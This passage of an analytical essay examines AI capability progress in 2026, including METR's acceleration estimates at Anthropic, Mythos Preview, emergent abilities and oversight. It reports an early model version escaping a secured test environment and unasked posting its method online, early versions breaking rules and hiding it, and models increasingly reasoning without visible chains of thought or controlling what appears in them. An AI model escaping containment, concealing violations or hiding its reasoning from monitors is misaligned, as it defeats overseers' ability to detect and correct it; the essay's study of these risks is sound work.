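The new horizons are also uncertain by a wide margin, because METR estimated most of the human times for these tasks. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, an error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons may also be too short, because METR normally leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time is therefore more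 reliable than any single model's horizon.

METR also gave the models work that a program can't score. In one task, the models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. But according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

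Reinforcement learning probably explains some of this difference, because it is harder to use when nobody can define success precisely or when results take a long time, as in choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's attempt to test them.

The judgment tasks are too few to show how quickly models are improving at this kind of work. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". This is a serious gap in the evidence for stepwise supervision, because an overseer must do similar work when it designs tests for a stronger model and judges arguments that no program can check. A model's coding horizon could double several times while its ability to do such work improves much less.

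### Time horizons in other kinds of work

METR has also estimated horizons in domains outside its main tasks, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the gap between two domains were three orders of magnitude, a model with a ten-hour horizon in software could have a 36-second horizon in the other domain.

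Horizons estimated from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML doubled about every five months and, in early 2026, were almost four times as long as METR's. But Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that horizons for real research work at those companies are far shorter than METR's chart suggests.

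## Which 2026 models were ahead of trend, and what do unreleased models show?

Until Claude Fable 5.2 set its record in November, the main candidate for a jump in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic withheld the model from general release, largely because it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software. Most of the evidence about its general capability therefore comes from Anthropic's own index, the AECI. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks.

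### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

The AECI uses the same kind of statistical model as the public ECI, but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. It covers about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Few models have results on both internal and public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

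Anthropic introduced a test for acceleration along with Mythos Preview. It takes the Claude models that set a new company record, chooses one of them as a break, and fits a straight line to the scores on each side. It then divides one slope by the other:

slope ratio = AECI points per year after the break ÷ AECI points per year before the break

A ratio of 1 means a constant pace, and a ratio of 2 means the pace doubled. Anthropic tried three breaks and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.28. The table shows the lowest and highest.

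| Break at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slopes before the break are almost the same, so the difference comes from the slopes after it. Only one new model follows Opus 4.6, and it came 61 days later. A rate of 67.4 points a year is about 11 points in 61 days. Changing Mythos Preview's score by one point would change that rate by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

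With the break at Opus 4.5, the later period is more than twice as long and includes two new models. Raising or lowering Mythos Preview's score by one point would then change the ratio by only about 0.2.

An error of a point or more is quite likely. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure how far ahead it was. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were wide. It also tried removing whole groups of benchmarks and models. To check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears, it repeated the analysis using only the data available at each past release. Anthropic concluded that the trend did bend upwards, but that the size of the bend depended heavily on which data it included.

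The distance from the earlier trend is a more stable measure, and Anthropic used it nine days later in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A line through the eight record-setting Claude models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of trend. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead, which is within the margin of error. With these revised figures, the slope ratio with the break at Opus 4.6 would be about 3.6 rather than 4.28, although Mythos Preview hadn't changed.

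Five months ahead of trend is probably a jump, though the wide error bars make this somewhat uncertain. This lead is smaller than the shift that came with reasoning models, which equaled seven to nine months of progress at the slower pace of that time.

### What might explain Mythos Preview?

One explanation for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is its larger size. Mowshowitz argues this in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, citing Opus 4.7's ordinary score as support. If Opus 4.7 came from a smaller class of model with similarly up-to-date training, its score shows roughly where Anthropic would have been without the increase in size. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may have used Mythos Preview's outputs to train Opus 4.7, which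 might otherwise have scored below the trend.

Moving to a larger model size would produce a one-off gain. Later models of that size would start from a higher level but would not necessarily improve faster.

Anthropic's main reason is different but compatible with the first. It says human researchers made specific advances without much help from AI, and that it confirmed this by interviewing the people involved. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can say least about publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive, though some outside reviewers saw more of them.

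AI may also have sped up the research. Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so progress speeds up by less than productivity does. Anthropic calculated that the fourfold gain would less than double the overall pace, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. Ryan Greenblatt gave a higher estimate, that the same fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. Any AI help in developing Mythos Preview itself must have come mostly from earlier, weaker models.

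Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried out a plan a person specified. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise thought that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos Preview.

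Finally, the score itself may be too high. Companies tend to improve what they measure, and Anthropic tracks most of the AECI's benchmarks during development. Anthropic concedes that this choice of benchmarks has its own selection effect, and calls benchmark selection its greatest source of uncertainty.

Tuning to internal tests is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though, because outsiders also saw a large one. In one unpublished machine-learning task, an early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights that the task's creators had found, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The creators estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the ideas that Mythos Preview found. This was a single task, and an unusually easy one to check, but Anthropic could not have trained its model to do well on it.

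The evidence in the spring suggested a real one-off gain from some mix of greater size and human research. The next large release seemed to support that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, says the model was Anthropic's most capable yet but its capabilities in AI research were on the expected trend. METR's testing was consistent with this.

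### Why a company's jump can look ordinary on the public frontier

Fable 5 was also close to the trend of the public ECI, within about a point, even though it was 4.8 points above Anthropic's previous best model on general release. Both can be true because Anthropic had been behind. When a company that isn't in the lead sets a new record, its step has two parts:

step over its own previous best = distance behind the leader + distance beyond the leader

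On the public index, Opus 4.8 scored 4.0 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and Fable 5 scored 0.8 points above it. So about five-sixths of Anthropic's step was catching up, and the highest score from any developer rose by only 0.8 points.

The same thing would have made Mythos Preview look less remarkable. In April 2026, Opus 4.6 was 3 to 4 points, or about three months of progress, behind the public leader, GPT-5.4 Pro. On the AECI, Mythos Preview was about 8 points above where the trend stood when Opus 4.6 came out, or about seven months of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate. If a month of progress means roughly the same on the two indices, OpenAI had already made a little under half of that step.

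For stepwise supervision, though, the relevant step is between Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's lead could have helped Anthropic supervise Mythos Preview only if Anthropic had been willing to use a competitor's model as an overseer and had been able to get enough access to it.

### METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

In November, METR published evidence that included unreleased models and made it harder to defend the view that Mythos Preview was only a one-off gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, and they held about fifteen interviews. They also had internal data on benchmark scores,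 training computation, staff numbers and how employees used AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

METR could not freely explore Anthropic's systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on Anthropic's own measurements of them.

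METR estimated that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis. An unreleased model has no release date, but METR could use the date on which most Anthropic employees got access to it.

After considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two years.

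| Comparison | Later pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's test in April, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic's test in April, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| Anthropic's estimate in a later system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models, released and unreleased | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (roughly 1.3–3) |

METR's ratio of 1.9 is nearly the same as the lower of Anthropic's two April ratios, but the evidence for it is much better. It covers a year of progress, whereas the faster trend after Opus 4.5 consisted, in April, of two models released over four and a half months. Both estimates depend on the AECI, which has become less reliable at high scores as models have mastered more of its benchmarks. The index also provides little evidence about open-ended work, on which the models were much weaker in METR's own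 tests.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. That share matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes progress about 1.8 times as fast by itself, slightly below the threshold. METR's figures are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought from reading the assessment that Anthropic already had, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

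Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. The public version of its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, according to Brinsa. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

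### How much can outsiders check?

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. The removed material included estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment about much of the evidence they can't see.

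Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Two other details affect how far to trust the assessment. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

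Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single step at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged pace, because their scores keep rising faster than the old trend. He had always doubted that account, though he says someone who looked only at released models could argue for it. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

That change is small compared with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter more as evidence of whether progress has sped up. Several high points in a row suggest a faster trend, while one high point followed by a return to the old slope is a one-off gain.

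The public ECI gives less support for a doubling, because its best scores rose at nearly the same pace from late 2024 to June 2026. METR's estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic may have underestimated its older models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's models would be better than their scores indicate.

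Catching up probably also explains part of the difference between 1.4 and 1.9. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the public index. A year later, Anthropic had the highest score. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a company has to improve about a fifth faster than that to close a 3-point gap in a year. This doesn't account for the whole difference, but it means that Anthropic's figure is not a good estimate of the pace at other companies.

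It is also unclear whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop it in the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would soon cancel the benefits of AI help, because more research labour sped up progress without faster growth in computing power. But he thinks such a shortage could still appear later. He also says some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress being easier than before, as with the gains from reinforcement learning, and these gains may run out.

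### The steps a developer faces

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. The next table compares the best Claude model on general release with the strongest one Anthropic is publicly known to have been using internally.

| Dates in 2026 | Best Claude model on general release | Strongest model known to be in use at Anthropic |
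|---|---|---|
| 5–23 February | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
| 24 February–15 April | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| 16 April–27 May | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
| 28 May–8 June | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
| From 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |

Anthropic may have had stronger models than these in some of the periods, but the table still shows that the public sequence of releases can mislead in both directions.

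The step in February was larger than any the public saw at the time. Anthropic staff started using the new model 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out. If Opus 4.6 was the strongest model Anthropic trusted then, the new model was ahead of it by up to seven months of progress. The gap may have been smaller, because the early version was probably somewhat weaker than the one Anthropic measured in April.

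The step to Fable 5 was probably smaller for Anthropic than it looked from outside, because Anthropic had already been using Mythos Preview for fifteen weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 places it between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in capability. An overseer based on Mythos Preview would therefore have been stronger than both Opus models and closer to Fable 5 than either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, likewise describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. A company that keeps its strongest model in-house can use it to supervise weaker models before releasing them, which is much easier than supervising a stronger model.

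This works only if the company trusts the stronger model. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released. People gave it harder tasks and more freedom than earlier models and watched it less closely, so its rare failures could do more damage.

The worst failures came from early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. It did, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. In rare cases, early versions also broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic says all the severe incidents happened before some of its most effective training changes. But its staff and some outside testers were already using these versions, so the company had to supervise models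 less well aligned than the one it later announced.

Outsiders rarely learn about these intermediate models until much later, if at all. Even data on the pace of progress often stays private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for acceleration among the evidence the public could not see.

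If METR is right that progress is now twice as fast, a three-month-old overseer is as far behind the newest model as a six-month-old one was in 2024 or 2025. To keep the gap the same, Anthropic would have to approve new overseers twice as often, and so do the necessary safety tests in half the time.

### Rules for testing between steps

Developers can break up a large step by testing a model while still training it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for tests after every doubling. In its first Frontier Safety Framework (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training.

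Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 was about a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Within an increase of that size, OpenAI's rule would have required six tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two, even without counting better methods.

Reasoning models show the weakness of rules based on computing power. Their extra training initially used little computing power compared with pretraining, so a rule that counted only raw computing power would have missed the step to o1. A rule based on effective compute would cover that step in principle, but the developer can estimate effective compute only after measuring how much better the new model is.

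In 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to publish a risk analysis for any model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it had already analysed in public. The rule covered capability gains from any source, including better training methods. But it set no numerical threshold for "significantly", so Anthropic decided whether a step was large enough. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the rule as applying to models it releases, which would exclude a model used only by its own staff.

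Anthropic tests several checkpoints of a model during training and considers the trend between them in its release decisions, but most of the results it publishes are for the final version. For Mythos Preview, it also held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely. It did this for the first time because early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable.

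A developer could instead set the trigger in index points, for example by testing each time a checkpoint scores 3 points above the last one tested. Outsiders could check such a rule more easily than a judgment. But the 90% intervals for recent models on the public ECI are 3 to 6 points wide, so a 3-point trigger would sometimes respond to noise and sometimes miss a real gain. The AECI uses more benchmarks, but it was least precise for Mythos Preview, the model for which such a rule would have mattered most.

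## Can small overall steps hide sudden gains in one skill?

Another weakness of a testing rule based on index points is that a model can gain a lot in one skill while its overall score barely moves. The 2025 version of the ECI used 38 benchmarks. If a model went from 10% to 90% on one of them and stayed the same on the rest, a plain average would rise by about 2 percentage points. The ECI isn't a plain average, but one surprising result still has little effect on the score of a model with many other results.

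An average can rise smoothly even when every skill in it appears suddenly. Suppose 36 skills each go from 0% to 100% overnight, one a month for three years. The average then rises by just under 3 percentage points every month.

Google DeepMind's plan tolerates sudden gains in a narrow skill if they are rare, but how safe that is depends on the skill. A sudden gain in guessing where a photo was taken would hardly matter to an overseer, but a sudden gain in hacking, or in reasoning without a written trace, could matter a great deal.

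### Twenty correct actions in a row

Many useful tasks are chains of actions in which one mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each action right with probability r, and mistakes are independent, its chance of completing n actions in a row is:

success on the whole task = rⁿ

A model that is 90% reliable on each action completes a 20-action task 12% of the time, while a model that is 98% reliable completes it 67% of the time.

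The next table applies the formula to eight hypothetical models. Each doubles its predecessor's odds of getting a single action right, so the steps in ability are equal under the logistic model.

| Model | Success on one action | Success on 20 actions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 80% | 1% |
| 4 | 89% | 9% |
| 5 | 94% | 30% |
| 6 | 97% | 54% |
| 7 | 98.5% | 73% |
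| 8 | 99.2% | 86% |

Every step was the same size, but someone who tested only the whole task would conclude that the first three models couldn't do it and that the skill appeared around model 5. Even with chaining, the success rate takes three steps to rise from 1% to 54%. The danger is greater for a developer whose trusted overseer is three models behind the new one, because the new model can often complete a task that the overseer almost never can.

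Real agents can also notice and fix mistakes, which makes long chains of actions easier to complete. If a model that gets each action right 90% of the time fixed half of its mistakes, it would complete 20 actions 36% of the time instead of 12%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden gains since at least 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near the level of random guessing and then rises steeply.

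Arithmetic was one of the clearest cases of a sudden gain. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Sums with four or five digits required the full model, with 175 billion parameters and about 13 times as much training compute. Google's LaMDA model needed 68 billion parameters for the arithmetic test that GPT-3 began to pass at 13 billion, so the size threshold depends on the model as well as the skill.

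Developers can also misread why a model lacks a skill. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that this type of model was unsuited to the task. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, later scored above chance when trained with roughly ten times as much compute as a smaller version.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many of these sudden gains came from the scoring. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that gets four of five digits right scores the same as one that gets none right. Counting the correct digits instead can turn a sudden rise into a gradual one, even though the model's answers are the same. The researchers also tried to create a sudden gain by changing the scoring. They used models that process images, in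 which nobody had reported emergent abilities and for which researchers tend to use gentler scoring. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, a sudden gain appeared when Schaeffer applied harsh scoring to one of these models.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise small, compounding improvements as emergence. On six of their tasks, models assigned steadily higher probability to the right answer while still scoring near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of the sudden gains were on classification tasks, where an answer doesn't have many parts that must all be right.

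*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports that objection. The paper follows models through training and scores them on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, using ordinary accuracy and two continuous measures based on the probabilities the model gives to each option. All three measures stay flat until pretraining loss falls below a certain level, then improve. Smoother scoring therefore removes some sudden gains but not all.

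### What later work has added

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reaches a similarly mixed conclusion and describes how both sides could be right. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results sometimes fall into two clusters, with some runs learning a skill and others not. The average over many runs can then improve gradually with size, even though each run either has the skill or lacks it. A developer usually can't afford to train its largest model more than once, so even a reliable trend in the average would give it only the odds that its next model will have the skill.

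Averages within a benchmark can mislead too. Berti and colleagues report that scores on easy and hard questions sometimes move in opposite directions as models grow. These changes can cancel out, so the overall score stays flat even when performance on both kinds of question changes a lot.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a model's internal organisation has changed so that a simpler mechanism explains the new behaviour. By that standard, a steep score curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and note that nobody has checked most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list against it.

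This is a reasonable way to settle what emergence means, but an overseer needs to know whether a model can complete a dangerous task. If breaking into a network takes 20 correct actions, it doesn't help the network's owner to know that the previous model usually got 18 of them right. Going from 12% to 67% is a real increase in danger, even if a different score would have risen smoothly.

The scoring dispute does affect whether anyone can predict the change. If a gain comes from chaining actions together, a developer can measure success on single actions and estimate when the model will be able to do the whole task. This doesn't work if the ability to perform one of those actions appears suddenly. The developer also has to know which actions to measure, which is easier for arithmetic than for deception.

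### Mythos Preview and cybersecurity

Mythos Preview's ability to attack software is the best-studied recent candidate for a sudden gain in one skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, using a modified version of the ECI method. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, was two to three months ahead.

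An earlier analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, found almost no jump. Written about a month after Anthropic announced the model, it pools several cyber tests and puts Mythos Preview less than one month ahead of trend, slightly behind GPT-5.5. Part of the disagreement concerns CyberGym, a benchmark in which models must trigger known software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, and the earlier analysis treats these scores as the best evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects both models were already near the highest achievable score, because the instructions don't make clear that a model must trigger one particular flaw.

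Epoch AI also had newer and harder benchmarks, and results for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received in April. Some of the first outside tests had used a weaker, early version that was very close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore probably the better one, though its interval of 3 to 13 months is wide.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to explain the lead. Much of it came from four sets of tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench. ExploitGym gives credit only if the model gains full control over what code the target runs. But ExploitBench gives partial credit for up to 16 capabilities on the way to that goal, and Mythos Preview also made a big gain there.

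It is less clear that the gain was specific to cybersecurity. *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of trend on Anthropic's general index, which is well inside the interval for Epoch AI's cybersecurity estimate. A broad improvement could therefore account for most of the cybersecurity lead.

The gain was also uneven within cybersecurity. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits but finds the evidence on finding flaws ambiguous. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for such flaws, so more searching may explain much of the rise. In curl, software that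 had already been heavily checked, including with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### The cyber range that Opus 4.6 almost finished

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how a small gain can look like a new ability. AISI built a simulated company network, called a cyber range, that an agent can take over only by completing 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But *How good is Mythos?* notes that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had completed 28 steps in its best attempt.

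The chain formula gives a rough idea of how little may have changed. A model that got each step right 96% of the time would finish all 32 steps in about 27% of attempts. At 93%, it would finish in about 10% of attempts and have a better than one in three chance of failing ten times in a row. These percentages are only illustrative, because the steps are not equally hard and agents can retry them.

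Ten attempts is also a very small sample. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good and had three successes between them, Mythos Preview would get all three by chance about one time in ten. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of its 10 attempts.

Anyone who had tracked the number of completed steps would have expected a model to finish this range soon, but would have had less warning about AISI's harder range, Cooling Tower. The April version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed every attempt.

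### Skills that affect oversight

For stepwise supervision, the most important skills are those that help an overseer judge a stronger model's work and those that help the stronger model hide its reasoning. Sudden gains can help the overseer as well as the stronger model. In an early example of judgment from Wei's list, researchers asked a model whether its own proposed answers were true. This identified correct answers better than the usual method, but only in the largest model they tried, which had 52 billion parameters.

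Most recent evidence concerns the supervised model. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well others can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly have one frontier model monitor another by reading its actions and chain of thought. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* set out the ways such oversight might get worse. By December, UK AISI's tests of new models suggested that this was happening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

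Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Monitoring the chain of thought reveals little if the important reasoning doesn't appear there. The Chinese news site ifeng describes a test of this ability by AISI in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI used mathematics problems and measured difficulty by how long a strong student would need. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student several times as long as the hardest ones any previously tested model could solve.

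Models have also become better at controlling what appears in their reasoning. When AISI told recent models to leave certain content out of their chain of thought, they succeeded more often than earlier models, though they still had difficulty doing so throughout very long reasoning. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had earlier treated the lack of this skill as reassuring, but that reassurance is now weaker.

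AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out.

### Were these changes gradual?

Control over written reasoning seems to have improved fairly gradually. Among the models AISI tested, however, the ability to solve problems without written reasoning rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra, whose overall ECI score was close to the existing trend. This is the clearest case so far of a sudden gain in a skill relevant to oversight within an ordinary overall step, although the evidence comes from one kind of mathematics test and a limited number of models.

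A sudden gain in one skill may have a gradual cause. An OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their pretraining gives them lower perplexity. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, so a skill that improves smoothly with loss would have improved very quickly that year, and testers who saw only occasional releases would have seen a jump. Other parts of training, namely reinforcement learning and training on text written by models, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

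Some changes to a model's design also help it reason without writing. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra uses one such change, recurrent depth, in which text passes through the same layers of the network repeatedly before the model produces the next token. Safety researchers worried that more of the reasoning would happen where nobody could read it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report this kind of change.

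Pachocki replied that the number of hidden steps Astra can take in sequence is not much larger than GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka adds that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that making a model larger would also let it do more computation before producing each token. If they are right, the new design may account for only a small part of the gain. Better pretraining would then be a more likely cause, and developers would find it harder to give up.

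A developer can test for this by having each checkpoint solve problems without writing out its reasoning. The results would show how much a monitor could still learn from the chain of thought, which an overall capability score can't show.

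## Do experts and users see steps of the same size?

People judge a new model by how it compares with their previous one on their own work, so their impressions of how large a step was often differ from the indices.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Their names led people to expect large improvements, but many people called both improvements modest.

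GPT-4.5 was at least 10 ECI points above GPT-4, but o1, which had come out in December 2024, was stronger. On Anthropic's version of the index, GPT-4.5 is 10 points above GPT-4o and 5.5 points below o1, so it was a step down on most technical work for anyone already using o1.

GPT-5 set a record, scoring 23.8 points above GPT-4. That gap is roughly two to three times the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, nine other models had held the record in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and each had contributed part of the gain.

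| Model used before GPT-5 | Months before GPT-5 | Step to GPT-5 in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 15 | 21.2 |
| o1 | 8 | 7.3 |
| o3 | 4 | 2.9 |
| o3-pro | 2 | 2.5 |

The same release was a step of 21 points for someone who had stayed with GPT-4o and 3 points for someone who had moved to o3. People who write about AI tend to try every new model, so they usually see the smaller step.

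Expectations also affected how large a step seemed. In replies to *tdko's shortform*, forum users compared GPT-5 with the very fast forecast in AI 2027. One pointed out that the forecast needed a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of the month, and the best models were at 75%. But GPT-5 was ahead of a slower forecast. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* lists it among four OpenAI and xAI models that reached a predicted task length one to three months early.

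### What users noticed in 2026

Pawel Jozefiak, who runs an AI agent on Anthropic's models, counted three releases in a year that felt like jumps: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra (Jozefiak, 2026, *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*). The first two were each about 5 ECI points above Anthropic's previous best model on general release. Astra was 4 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the scores Lee gives, but only 2 points above Fable 5.1, the Claude model Jozefiak compared it with. Astra impressed Jozefiak most at operating a computer, where it seemed "a generation ahead".

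A programmer could have had the opposite impression. Lee also gives separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

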